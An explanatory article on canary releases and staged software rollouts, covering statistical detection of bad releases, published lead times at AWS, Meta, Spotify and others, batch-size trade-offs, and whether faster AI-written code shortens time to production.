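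A simultaneous control can mislead too if its machines have been running for days, because a newly started canary has an empty cache and may be slow at first. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for users of an open-source deployment tool, therefore recommends a fresh copy of the old version as the control, started at the same time as the canary and with the same number of machines and amount of traffic. Both groups then warm up together, and only the version differs.

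Machine-learning models are harder to compare because the data they receive may change during the test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that a team retrains because the world has changed, as when fraudsters adopt a new trick. The new model may have learned from corrupted data, and the canary runs while the change is still happening. By the formula above, telling 89% accuracy from 90% also takes about 14,700 answers in each group, and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

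### Many measurements and Google's Canary Analysis Service

A release may slow responses or use more memory without raising the error rate, so engineers want to check several measurements at once. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a healthy release goes through 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

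Making each check stricter reduces false alarms but lengthens the wait. With 12 checks, a team could cut the false-alarm rate of each to about 0.4% to keep the overall rate near 5%. Telling a 0.2% error rate from 0.1% would then take about 41,000 requests per group instead of 23,500. Google's handbook suggests choosing the few measurements, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect what users notice.

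Google's system for these decisions is the Canary Analysis Service, or CAS. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) reported in *Canary Analysis Service* that CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes every day. A separate deployment tool updates some machines, then sends CAS a list of canary machines, a list of control machines and the period to compare. CAS runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and returns PASS or FAIL. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails.

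CAS returns no confidence score because each deployment tool would need its own threshold for interpreting one, and Google wanted to make that decision in one place.

In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data. On a service with 1,000 requests per second, a 1% canary receives 3,000 requests in that time. As the table shows, that is about enough to detect a rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.5%. Five minutes would reveal a crash or a broken operation, but not the 20-hour leak.

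With so many checks, CAS would raise constant false alarms if it treated every unusual result as a fault. It therefore keeps a record of how each check turned out in earlier deployments of the same program, giving more weight to recent results and those from similar locations. If a check usually fails when the program is updated, CAS ignores the failure. For example, if a program's processor use regularly differs by more than 1% between canary and control, CAS soon stops flagging such differences, though it takes longer to stop flagging larger ones.

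If an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS eventually learns to treat its behaviour as normal. CAS can also reject a good change. Davidovič and Beyer describe a new version that takes twice as long per request but does a much better job, and CAS would flag it separately in every location. Its comparisons are relative, so they work badly for measurements that are usually zero, where a single error is an infinite relative increase. Some Google engineers distrusted the verdicts, overrode a FAIL, and caused an incident by deploying a broken release.

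Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem, and they report noticeably more postmortems among groups that do not use it. They give no rates, and those groups may differ in other ways. They also write that the system's effect was very hard to measure because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen.

Spinnaker's guidance is more forgiving when there are many measurements. It groups them and scores the canary out of 100, so one failed check does not necessarily stop the release unless the team has marked it as critical. It suggests starting with a three-hour canary, a verdict each hour and a pass mark of 95. It also recommends at least 50 data points per measurement in each verdict, which a measurement taken once a minute supplies in under an hour. These are points in time, not requests, so on a service with one request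 per second, a 1% canary would receive only 36 requests an hour and most of the 50 points would be empty.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

The sample sizes above assume that engineers test once, after all the data are in. That is a poor fit for a canary, because a team wants to stop a terrible release in the first minute. But testing repeatedly as data arrive, which statisticians call *peeking*, makes a false alarm more likely.

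*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix engineers often ran statistical tests several times during a canary, although the tests were designed to be run only once. The researchers simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. At a 5% significance level, testing each canary once would have given about five false alarms. Repeated testing gave 64 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 57 with the Mann–Whitney test.

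Netflix replaced them with a *sequential test*, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often engineers look. It raised no false alarms in the same simulation. For each version, the test estimates the share of observations that falls below each possible value and puts a margin of error around the estimate. It reports a difference as soon as the two versions' margins stop overlapping anywhere. The margins have to hold at every moment of the canary simultaneously, so they are wider than those of a test used once. With 1,000 observations and a 5% error limit, the sequential margin is about 8.7 percentage points either way, against 4.3 for the single test. Matching the single test's precision takes about four times as much data.

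Comparing whole distributions also catches faults that an average can hide. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the video starting. A release could leave the average delay unchanged but lengthen the longest delays, which affect viewers with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave.

Lindon and colleagues describe two real canaries in which a new version of the Netflix app went to a randomly chosen group of users. In one, the new version lengthened the delay before videos started. The sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds at a 1% significance level, when the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in each case. Detecting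 a fault in 65 seconds instead of 30 minutes cuts the harm done before detection by about 96% if the same users are exposed.

Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and its service has a great deal of traffic. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) also used a sequential test, and compared four schedules for widening a rollout. The test detected about 98% of real differences and raised false alarms in 1% to 4% of cases with no real difference. But detection took an average of 52 to 63 hours, because the test needed about 12,000 observations and they arrived at roughly 200 an hour.

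Sequential tests save the most time on bad releases. A good release never triggers the alarm, so the team needs another rule for when to stop the canary. Netflix lets its engineers choose a difference too small to matter, and ends the canary once the test shows that any real difference is smaller. With a threshold of five percentage points and a 5% error limit, the canary may need up to 52,000 observations in each group. At ten observations a second, that takes almost an hour and a half, while a badly broken release would be removed within seconds. Most changes are good, so the longer wait affects a service's usual lead time more than the quick removal of bad releases does.

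A test also cannot detect a crash that has not happened yet. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) addresses this problem for memory leaks on users' devices. Some devices have little free memory or heavy use and crash within minutes, while others last for hours. The method estimates how many devices would have run out of memory by now if all of them had the new version, and how many if all had the old one, then compares the two. In a real canary that split devices evenly between the versions, it detected a rise in these crashes almost immediately.

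That was possible because the weakest devices crashed early. In a data centre where every server has the same memory and the same load, all of them run out of memory at about hour 20, so counting crashes gives no earlier warning. The team has to watch memory use directly or wait for the crashes.

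## How long does a change take to reach every user at a large service?

A change has to collect enough requests and enough hours at every stage, not once. Installing the new version takes time too, and a stage that ends at night may have to wait until morning before the next can begin. One formula covers all of this:

*stage time = installation + the longer of (fixed bake time) and (requests needed ÷ canary's request rate) + wait for a permitted time window*

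The fixed bake and the wait for enough requests run at the same time, so the delay is the longer of the two. Traffic determines which is longer. If a quiet Region receives 60 Create requests an hour and its one box handles a tenth of them, the box needs almost 17 hours to collect 100, even though the fixed bake for a one-box stage is only an hour. In a Region with a hundred times the traffic, the box collects 100 requests in ten minutes, so the delay is the fixed hour.

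A change's lead time in production is at least the sum of the stage times. The full lead time also includes the earlier build and tests. It ends when the last installation finishes, because every user then has the change and the final bake is only for catching late faults.

### AWS's pipeline

The minimum waits that AWS gives for a typical pipeline add up as follows when there are five waves:

| Waiting time | Hours |
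|---|---|
| Five one-box stages, 1 hour each | 5 |
| First wave | 12 |
| Waves 2 to 4, at 2 to 4 hours each | 6–12 |
| **Until the last wave can be installed everywhere** | **23–29** |
| Wave 5 | 2–4 |
| **Until the pipeline has finished** | **25–33** |

These totals are calculated from AWS's minimums; AWS does not state them itself. They leave out installation and the extra bake time that teams add for single Regions, zones and cells within a wave. AWS says a typical pipeline takes much longer, about four or five business days, to deploy a change to all Regions. Larger or highly critical services take longer still. AWS's engineers shorten the bakes only in rare emergencies.

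Much of the gap comes from the time windows. AWS's pipelines may start deployments only when an engineer can respond quickly, which excludes nights, weekends and office holidays. For example, suppose a pipeline may start deployments only between 09:00 and 16:00 on working days. Each wave begins with one box, where the change bakes for an hour. The pipeline then installs the change on the rest of the wave, one zone at a time, which takes three hours for three zones. An installation already under way may run past 16:00. The change is ready for its first production box at 09:00 on Monday.

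| Day | With four-hour bakes after wave 1 | With two-hour bakes after wave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wave 1 | Wave 1 |
| Tuesday | Wave 2 | Wave 2 and one box of wave 3 |
| Wednesday | Wave 3 | Rest of wave 3, then wave 4 |
| Thursday | Wave 4 | Wave 5, complete at 13:00 |
| Friday | Wave 5, complete at 13:00 | |

With four-hour bakes, each wave takes up a whole day. In wave 2, the change goes onto one box at 09:00 on Tuesday and onto the other machines between 10:00 and 13:00, then bakes until 17:00, an hour after the window has closed. Wave 3 therefore waits until Wednesday. By the time the last Regions have the change, 100 hours have passed since Monday morning. Baking took 29 of those hours, installation took 15, and waiting for the window to open took 56.

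Two-hour bakes remove only six hours of baking, but the change arrives a full day earlier because it waits through one fewer night. Similarly, a bake that overruns the deployment window by a few minutes can delay the change by a day. If the team also avoids deploying on Fridays, as many at AWS do, wave 5 of the slower schedule moves to the following Monday, and the rollout takes just over a week.

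The example's total matches AWS's four or five days, so time windows are enough to explain the gap. But the example assumes a three-hour installation, and real pipelines may divide the time differently. AWS published its figures in June 2020 and may have changed its defaults since.

### What other companies' figures measure

Few companies publish how long a change takes to get from merge to the last user. Others publish the time between two stages or the time for one rollout. Meta has published the most detail. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's deployment tool and reports data from more than 30,000 pipelines over three weeks in April and May 2023. At regular services, the median deploy step, in which the tool installs a release in phases and checks its health, took about 38 minutes, and the slowest 1% took about 24 hours or more. At the 195 largest services,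 the median was 33 minutes and the slowest 1% took at least 52 hours.

At regular services, installing the new version took only 21% of the deploy step's time, and baking took 32%. The other 47% was custom work before and after each group of machines was updated, such as redirecting traffic or running end-to-end tests. The installation time in the stage-time formula should therefore include this work.

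Meta's medians leave out the wait for a deployment to start. About 55% of the pipelines for regular services deploy a change as soon as it passes its tests, but 25% deploy at a fixed time each day and 17% once a week. If developers merge evenly through the week, a change in a weekly pipeline waits three and a half days on average for a 38-minute deployment, so the deployment takes less than 1% of the total time. The largest services rely more on schedules. Only 16% of their pipelines deploy continuously, 37% deploy weekly, and 28% need a person to approve the final stage.

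A change can also wait because nobody starts a deployment. Facebook's engineers had found the fault behind a widely reported 2014 outage and merged a fix, but two months passed without a deployment, and the old code failed. The company now sends a service's owners a ticket if they have not updated it for 30 days, or 42 days if it has little traffic, and notifies their managers after 63 days. As a result, 96% of services deploy at least weekly.

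Microsoft updates Azure API Management, a service through which customers publish their own programming interfaces, first in canary Regions and a pilot Region, then in the remaining Regions over several phases. It tells customers to expect at least 24 hours between phases of the production rollout. With three phases after the pilot, the last Regions get an update at least three days after the pilot Region. Premium tier customers receive it several hours after other customers in the same Region.

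Google's five-minute minimum for a canary evaluation applies to only part of one stage, and a service may run many evaluations before a change reaches every user.

Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports that the company moved its backend services, which run on the servers behind the app, to a new version of Java in three days. An AI coding agent changed the code, and a separate system scheduled the changes. An earlier Java upgrade, before Spotify had that system, took eight months and about 2,000 semi-automated code changes. The later upgrade was faster mainly because Spotify no longer asked hundreds of teams to do the work themselves. The three-day figure is Spotify's clearest for its backend, but it covers many changes to many services, so it does not give the lead time of one change. If Spotify counted the migration as finished only once the new code was running,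 however, each service's change took at most three days.

This year, an automated upgrade of a shared library at Spotify passed its checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer writes in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that the company has since begun scheduling automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns each service. An automated change that is ready at 18:00 on a Friday would then wait until Monday, however quickly an AI wrote it. This delay matters more as the number of changes grows, a trend described in InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

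The company's mobile app has a full published timetable. Spotify follows version 8.9.2 through a two-week cycle:

- **Friday 20 September to Thursday 26 September:** developers merge changes. Each morning, employees and outside volunteers receive a test version with everything merged so far.
- **Friday 27 September:** the release team splits off a copy of the code for this version, and from then on accepts only critical fixes. Teams test their own features by hand, and a wider group of volunteers uses the app over the weekend.
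- **Monday 30 September:** the team submits the app to the app stores.
- **Tuesday 1 October:** after the stores approve it, a small percentage of users can get the new version.
- **Wednesday 2 October:** all users can.

A change merged on the first day therefore takes 12 days to become available to everyone, and one merged just before the split takes five. A change that just misses the split goes into the next version, so it also takes 12 days. Employees and volunteers who use the daily test version still get that change by the next morning, more than a week before it is available to everyone.

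Changes reach users faster at some companies, such as ResortPass, which has only eleven services. As its engineer Chris explains in *How We Ship*, a scheduler installs the latest main code of each service on a *staging* environment, a rehearsal copy of production, at 11:00 every weekday. A day later the same version goes to production unless a problem has come up. A change merged at 10:59 on Monday reaches production on Tuesday, while one merged at 11:01 arrives on Wednesday. A change merged after 11:00 on a Friday arrives the following Tuesday.

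Shopify, whose software runs online shops, is far larger and was once much faster. Johnson, an engineer there, described a pipeline that took about 15 minutes from merge to production, and the team still found it too slow. In another account, Shopify sends a random 5% of requests to its canary and gives developers ten minutes to test a change there before it goes to production. On a service with 1,000 requests per second, such a canary handles 30,000 requests in ten minutes, enough to distinguish a 0.2% error rate from 0.1%, but faults that take longer to appear would get past it.

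The table lists the figures by what they measure.

| Service | Source and date | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, typical pipeline | AWS, 2020 | 4–5 business days | One change, to all users |
| Azure API Management | Microsoft, undated | At least 24 hours | Per stage |
| Google, canary evaluation | Davidovič and Beyer, 2018 | At least 5 minutes | Part of one stage |
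| Meta, regular services | Grubic and colleagues, 2023 | Median 38 minutes; slowest 1% about 24 hours or more | Deploy step, to all users |
| Meta, a storage service | Grubic and colleagues, 2023 | 2–3 working days | Deploy step, to all users |
| Meta, web tier | Grubic and colleagues, 2023 | Every 3 hours | Time between releases |
| Spotify, backend | Spotify, 2026 | 3 days | One migration across many services |
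| Spotify, mobile app | Spotify, 2025 | 5–12 days; next morning for testers | Merge until all users can install it |
| Shopify | Johnson, undated | About 15 minutes | Merge to production |
| ResortPass | Chris, undated | 1–2 days, longer over a weekend | Merge to production |

The 5–12 days for Spotify's app and the 1–2 days for ResortPass are calculated from the companies' timetables. All the figures describe releases that go smoothly. At Meta, 5.4% of deploy steps at regular services failed, and the changes in a failed release have to go out with a later one. If an AWS batch fails in its last wave on Friday, every harmless change in it may need another week. Bugs in shared code can also stop a release. Meta's developers report roughly one a day, and the deployment tool then cancels every waiting release that contains it, which adds up to about 14% of all programs due for deployment.

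### Why the times differ

**The number of stages matters more than the number of machines.** Meta's web tier runs on more than half a million machines, yet the company releases a new version every three hours. Its storage service takes two or three days because the deployment has more than 20 phases, most covering one Region each. Installation takes about 25 minutes per phase. The pipeline then waits for problems to appear, for an hour in the early phases and ten minutes in the later ones, and it runs only between 09:00 and 18:00 on working days. Six early phases would take 8.5 hours and fill the first day. Another 14 would take just over eight hours and finish late on the second day, if no phase had to be repeated.

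A new version of a program that Meta runs on every machine in its fleet takes more than a week to roll out, in 43 phases. Each machine periodically checks for the new version and downloads it, so the installation time includes the wait for that check. Some command-line tools that Meta's engineers run need longer bakes, such as eight hours, because few people use them and the length of a bake depends on how many requests the new version has handled.

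AWS limits the number of stages by grouping Regions into waves. In the example above, each wave took one working day. At that pace, updating 24 Regions one at a time would take 24 working days, or nearly five weeks, which fits AWS's remark that this method could take weeks. Adding a new Region to the last wave hardly lengthens the deployment, but a sixth wave would add a working day.

**A more damaging failure justifies a longer wait.** Other companies run their own services on AWS and Azure, so one bad change there can stop thousands of businesses at once. At Azure, central policies set the bake times, and individual developers cannot shorten them. Microsoft explains that office workers may come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, and customers may create new virtual machines over a longer period, so a change has to run long enough to be tested by all of these uses. This supports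 a bake time of most of a day, which fits within the 24 hours between API Management phases. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, written for customers who deploy their own software, also calls for bake times of hours and days, not minutes.

At Meta, a failed deployment of a complex service may cause a partial outage that takes hours to repair. Some teams with fully automatic pipelines therefore still deploy at a fixed time in the morning, so that repairs don't run into the night. The largest services also set strict limits for their health checks. In about 41% of their deploy steps, a check reported a problem and a person decided to go ahead anyway. The formula does not include the delay from these reviews.

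The web tier can deploy faster because its health checks are quick and accurate. A release goes first to the servers that handle Meta employees' own traffic, then to 2% of the public traffic, then to the rest. Every minute, the deployment tool compares three measures, each averaged over three minutes, with their values before the deployment: fatal errors, unavailable copies of the program, and how often the program writes error messages. These checks run during installation, so the pipeline has no separate bake period. If each rollout ends before the next begins, a change that just misses one release reaches everyone within about six hours.

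**Some services are harder to update or roll back.** A database often keeps three copies of each piece of data on different machines and needs two of them to answer a request. If the pipeline restarts two of those machines at once, customers lose access to that data. Meta therefore lets such a service specify which machines can safely restart together, and the deployment system installs the update in small groups. The web tier stores no such copies, but it still needs enough machines to handle its visitors, so when traffic is high, fewer of them restart at once. This makes a deployment at quiet hours about three times as fast as one at the busiest.

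A fast rollback also makes a short bake less risky. *Slack Mobile Release Train Optimization* (Zakharov, 2023) lists the lack of fast rollbacks as one reason mobile apps differ from web services. If Spotify finds a severe fault after its app has gone to the first users, it can pause the rollout, but it cannot remove the new version from their phones. The team has to fix the fault and send a new version through the app stores, or sometimes cancel the release and ship the changes in a later version. More than 95% of releases reach all users.

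**The operator may not control the installation.** Slack cannot decide when an app store approves its app, and review takes days, sometimes in several rounds. Spotify measured its release cycle and found that most of the time went on waiting for store approval and on testing and fixing serious bugs. It also found that when a step finished outside working hours, up to 12 hours passed before anyone started the next one. A program now starts each step as soon as the conditions are met, which has shortened the average cycle by about eight hours.

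After approval, each user still has to install the update, and some never do. Finch's *App Release Schedule*, from a small app maker, gives the usual time as three days to reach half of its daily users and four days to reach 70%. If two fifths of those left kept updating each day, 90% would have the new version after about six days and 99% after almost eleven. The real pace probably slows towards the end, since the most willing users update first. Spotify's "100%" on 2 October means that every user could get the new version, whether or not they had installed it.

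Feature flags give some of this control back to the operator. Version 8.9.2 was meant to bring audiobooks to more countries. The audiobook code had been in the app for several earlier versions, switched off for the public. Once enough people were using the new version, the team turned the feature on from its own servers, first for a small percentage of users in certain countries and then, over the following days, for all users there. The team could have turned it off again without waiting for a store to approve an update or for users to install one.

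## Does writing code faster get changes to production sooner?

An AI tool that writes code in seconds speeds up only the first step in getting a change to users. AWS reports that, long before such tools existed, a change at Amazon took 16 days on average to get from *check-in*, when a developer hands over finished code for release, to production. Teams typically spent a day and a half writing the code and less than an hour building and deploying it. The change spent almost 14 days waiting for someone to start a build, run the tests or begin a deployment.

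Instant coding would have saved a day and a half out of 16, or about a tenth. The 16 days may or may not include the time spent writing the code. A count that starts at check-in should exclude it, but the parts add up to roughly 16 days only if it is included. If it is excluded, the whole process took 17.5 days and the saving is still about a tenth.

The same limit applies whenever one step of several gets faster:

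*total time = writing time ÷ speed-up + time for everything else*

Writing code ten times as fast would have cut Amazon's 16 days to 14.7, and writing it a hundred times as fast would have cut them to 14.5.

Amazon decided to automate the steps after check-in, and the pilot team it highlights cut its time from check-in to production by 90%. Faster coding helps a team like that much more. The table is based on the assumptions that every team takes Amazon's day and a half to write a change, that the pilot team started from the 16-day average, and that a working day has eight hours.

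| Pipeline | Writing | Everything after | Time saved by instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, before automation | 1.5 days | 14.5 days | 9% |
| Amazon's pilot team, after automation | 1.5 days | 1.6 days | 48% |
| AWS, typical pipeline | 1.5 days | 4–5 days | 23–27% |
| Meta, median regular service | 1.5 days | 38 minutes | 95% |

The AWS and Meta rows overstate the saving because they leave out code review and testing, but the order is still clear. For a service whose changes take most of a week to reach all users, instant coding removes about a quarter of the time between starting a change and finishing its rollout.

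During Amazon's 14 days, changes waited for someone to press a button and nobody learned anything about them, so automation could remove the delay without losing information. The days that an AWS change spends in its rollout are different, because engineers can observe how the change behaves while it bakes in its first Region. Faster coding is a good reason to remove any remaining idle waiting, but it does not make a memory leak appear sooner.

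On a fixed deployment schedule, writing code faster gets only some changes out sooner. If a pipeline deploys once a week, finishing the code a day and a half earlier lets a change catch an earlier deployment about 21% of the time (1.5 ÷ 7). Those changes arrive a week sooner, and the rest arrive on the same day as before. Faster coding also saves little time on repairs, because a rolled-back change starts again at the first stage even if an AI tool rewrites it within minutes.

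### Many batches in one pipeline

A long rollout does not by itself limit how many changes reach production per day, because a pipeline like the one at AWS holds several batches at once.

Meta released many more changes to its main web codebase in 2024 than in 2017, but they took about as long on average to reach production. *Scaling Releases*, by Kotovs and McGinty, reports that Meta moved the codebase from three releases a day to about ten when it adopted continuous releases in 2017, and kept a similar pace in 2024. Over those seven years, the usual release grew to contain several times as many changes, while the average time from committing a change to running it in production stayed at about 4.5 hours.

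A release goes first to employees, then to a small share of public traffic, then to everyone. These three phases run largely independently, and each takes the newest release that has passed the previous phase, so the employee phase may update several times while the later phases are still rolling out an older version. Ten releases a day means one every 2.4 hours, so a change waits about 1.2 hours on average for the next release. The three phases then take up to three hours, for a total of up to 4.2 hours, which is close to the measured average.

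Other Meta pipelines also skip versions. Grubic and colleagues report that 58.7% of releases at regular services are canceled, commonly because a newer release replaced them before they deployed. The newer release normally contains the older one's changes, so those changes still reach production, but in a larger batch.

Google advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's measurements. For example, if batch A's canary slows down a shared database while batch B's canary is running, both will look slow, and the team may reject B for a fault in A. Engineers also have to keep track of which version is running where, which is hardest during an emergency.

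AWS partly departs from this advice, because one batch may be on a single box in the second wave while the next batch is on a single box in the first. The batches are in different Regions, so the pipeline can compare each with old code nearby, and they can affect each other only through systems the Regions share. Meta allows canaries of several releases in parallel but lets only one release at a time into the deploy step.

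In all three cases, each stage holds one batch at a time, so a pipeline can start a new batch only when its first stage is free. Extra changes have to go into larger batches.

### The cost of larger batches

If a service's first production stage takes an hour and its pipeline may start deployments during eight hours a day, it can start eight deployments a day. When developers merge 40 changes a day, each deployment contains an average of 5 changes, and if AI tools raise that to 400 a day, the average rises to 50.

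Suppose 1% of changes are bad, and that one bad change is enough to make its batch fail. If *p* is the share of bad changes and *n* the number in the batch, all of them are good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

*chance that the batch fails = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Batches of 5 fail 5% of the time, and batches of 50 fail 39% of the time. The average change is no worse than before, but far more good changes now share a batch with a bad one.

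If a failed batch delivers nothing and all its changes go back into the queue, a slot delivers *n*(1 − *p*)^*n* changes on average.

| Changes per batch | Batches that fail | Changes delivered per slot | Changes delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.8 | 38 |
| 25 | 22% | 19 | 156 |
| 50 | 39% | 30 | 242 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 293 |
| 200 | 87% | 27 | 214 |
| 400 | 98% | 7 | 57 |

Delivery peaks where the gain from adding one more change equals the loss from the extra failures. Setting the derivative of *n*(1 − *p*)^*n* to zero gives *n* = −1/ln(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly 1/*p*, or 100 changes. At that size a batch succeeds with probability 1/*e*, about 37%, so the peak is:

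*most changes delivered per slot ≈ 1 ÷ (e × p)*

With 1% bad changes, that is about 37 per slot, or about 290 a day.

A team that merges 400 changes a day is above this peak. If it limits batches to 100 changes, its queue grows by about 107 changes a day. After a five-day week, about 535 changes are waiting, which would take nearly two days to deliver. If the pipeline instead puts every waiting change into the next batch, batches grow past 100 and fewer changes reach production each day. In both cases, writing code faster lengthens lead time.

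Few teams would want to run at the peak, because five of the eight daily batches would fail. With the 5% canary and 20% fault from the earlier error-budget example, each failure is equivalent to 0.3 minutes of full outage. Over 22 working days, about 110 failures would use 33 of the 43 minutes that a 99.9% target allows each month. A team that accepts one failed batch in ten can put only about ten changes in each batch, so it delivers about 72 changes a day.

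Time windows make this worse when AI agents work around the clock. If 400 changes arrive evenly over 24 hours and the window opens at 09:00 after 16 closed hours, 267 changes are waiting. If they are sent as one batch, the batch fails 93% of the time. Far fewer changes build up overnight when people write code during office hours.

The model is rough, and it depends on four assumptions:

- **Faults are independent.** Two changes that are harmless alone may fail together, and larger batches contain many more such pairs. That would make large batches worse than the table shows.
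- **Every bad change fails in the first hour.** A slow fault passes the first stage and stops the batch later, after days of travel instead of an hour.
- **A retried change carries the same 1% risk.** In reality, engineers usually learn something from a failure, so a second attempt should go better.
- **No later stage is slower than the first.** AWS bakes a change for at least 12 hours after the first wave. If a pipeline admits no new code to that Region in the meantime, only one batch a day gets through, with all 400 changes in it. Even if the one-box stage has already caught nine out of ten bad changes, a batch that large still fails about a third of the time. If the pipeline does admit new code during the bake, an alarm in the tenth hour could come from any of several batches.

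The 1% rate is at least plausible. Meta's 5.4% failure rate for deploy steps matches it if a typical batch holds five or six changes, and ING's 2.4% is higher even though it counts only serious incidents. The rate may also stay steady as volume rises. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (2026) that its incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

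### Raising the peak

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, reached the same limit years before AI wrote much code. Its engineering team grew from a few dozen people to well over a hundred but still deployed the site about 40 times a day, or once every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. McKinley (2017), who worked there for seven years, writes in *The Push Train* that "you can only fit so many end-to-end deploys in a day" and that for a while he got up at dawn to fit more in.

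Etsy then took most of its risky work out of the queue. Changes that only altered a setting, such as turning on a feature flag, went through a faster lane that skipped the tests. Engineers marked code that no user could reach yet "DARK", and whoever deployed next included it. Engineers deployed the remaining changes in groups of about three, and each person checked their own change before the group moved on. A chatbot managed the order and stopped the group if anyone reported a problem.

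In the batch model, if half of the 400 changes are dark, meaning they cannot affect users, the share of bad changes drops from 1% to 0.5% and the peak doubles to about 590 changes a day. The risk returns when someone turns the feature on, but they can turn it off again in seconds. McKinley calls such setting changes safe, or at least quick to undo, although AWS stages them like code.

The peak delivery rate is inversely proportional to the defect rate, so a team that halves its defect rate can deliver twice as many changes through the same stages without changing any bake time. If AI tools doubled both the number of changes and the share that are bad, the team would have twice as many changes to deliver and half the capacity to deliver them.

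If the error messages identify the bad change, the team can remove it and resend the others in the next slot. Each batch then needs at most two slots, so batches of 100 would deliver about 485 changes a day instead of 293, and larger batches would deliver even more.

If nothing identifies the faulty change, the team can search for it by *bisection*, which means testing half of the batch, then half of whichever part contains the fault, and so on. With 50 changes to search, this takes up to six more runs. At an hour per canary, the search would take most of a working day and block every other batch, so engineers prefer to search in test environments, where they can do many runs at once.

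Testing changes in batches involves the same trade-off. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) explains that a single passing run for 50 changes saves 49 runs, while a failing run requires a search for the change that caused the failure. Its BatchStop4 method bisects the failing batch until four changes remain, then tests each one. This works well for faults that tests can reproduce. The existing tests have already missed any fault that first appears in a canary, so engineers may have to write a new test before they can search this way.

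**Separating risky changes from safe ones.** *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) criticises fixed-size batches because some changes are much riskier than others. Suppose a tenth of the changes cause nine tenths of the faults, and the team can tell which they are. It could use four of its eight daily slots for 360 safe changes, in batches of 90, and the other four for 40 risky ones, in batches of 10. The pipeline would deliver about 340 changes a day, compared with 242 in mixed batches of 50. Nearly all the extra changes delivered would be safe ones, and most of the risky ones would still be waiting at the end of the day. The scheme also depends on predictions of risk, which may be wrong.

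If the same 400 changes are spread across ten services with their own pipelines, the company has 80 slots a day instead of eight. Each batch then contains five changes, and the peak rises to about 2,900 changes a day. AWS typically gives even a single small service five pipelines, one each for application code, infrastructure, operating-system patches, settings and operators' tools, so a code change that fails its tests doesn't hold up a security patch.

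Splitting a system into separately deployed services helps only if a failure in one doesn't roll back the others. At AWS, a team's shared alarm rolls back all of its deployments in a Region together. If ten services of one team each deploy five changes in the same hour, the chance that at least one batch is bad is 39%, the same as for a single batch of 50, and the alarm for one bad batch rolls back the other nine. McKinley opposed splitting Etsy's site until the company had tried everything else, because more separate parts take more work to run.

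Meta's web codebase uses nearly all of these measures. Kotovs and McGinty report that it receives thousands of changes a day. Suppose it receives 3,000, or 300 per release. If 1% of them were bad, 95% of releases would contain a bad change. To reduce that to 10% of releases, no more than about one in 2,800 released changes could be bad.

Meta gets closer to that figure by testing early. A single change may pass thousands of targeted tests before reviewers accept it. When a test fails after the merge, software checks whether a recent change caused the failure and, if so, removes that change along with others for the same feature. More than 95% of releases now go out without manual work, although each contains several times as many changes as in 2017. Some products have also moved to their own release pipelines, so their teams can skip a release or roll one back without affecting the rest of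 the site.

Meta also lets some faults through. It stops a release only for serious problems, because stopping for every regression would delay the urgent fixes in the same release. It relies on product teams to hide risky features behind flags, and expects to ship a fix in the next release, a few hours later. This policy depends on a short lead time. If a release took five days to reach all of a service's users, the same fault would last for most of a week, so the operators would have to stop more releases. A long rollout therefore reduces throughput indirectly.

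### Does deployment set the pace of AI's effects?

The same reasoning appears in a broader dispute about how quickly AI will change the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI is a transformative technology, but that its effects will arrive at the speed of human and organisational change more than at the speed of AI progress. Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Like a canary release, a trial exposes a limited group, compares it with a control, and lasts as long as the effects take to appear.

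*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another reason to expect such delays to last: AI spreads slowly in high-stakes uses largely because of safety. On this view, AWS's delay of four or five days is sensible because it limits failures that could stop thousands of businesses, and better coding tools do not change that reason.

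In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After developers adopted successive AI tools, they recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases. The gains shrink at each step where a person still has to review, combine or launch the work.

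Demirer and colleagues summarise the effect in one number, an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the work that AI speeds up and the human effort that follows it. A value this far below 1 means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a step depends equally on code and on human effort, and the effort stays fixed. With this elasticity, output is:

*output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)*

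Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits output. The real production chain has several such steps, each with its own weights, so these percentages only illustrate how quickly the gains shrink.

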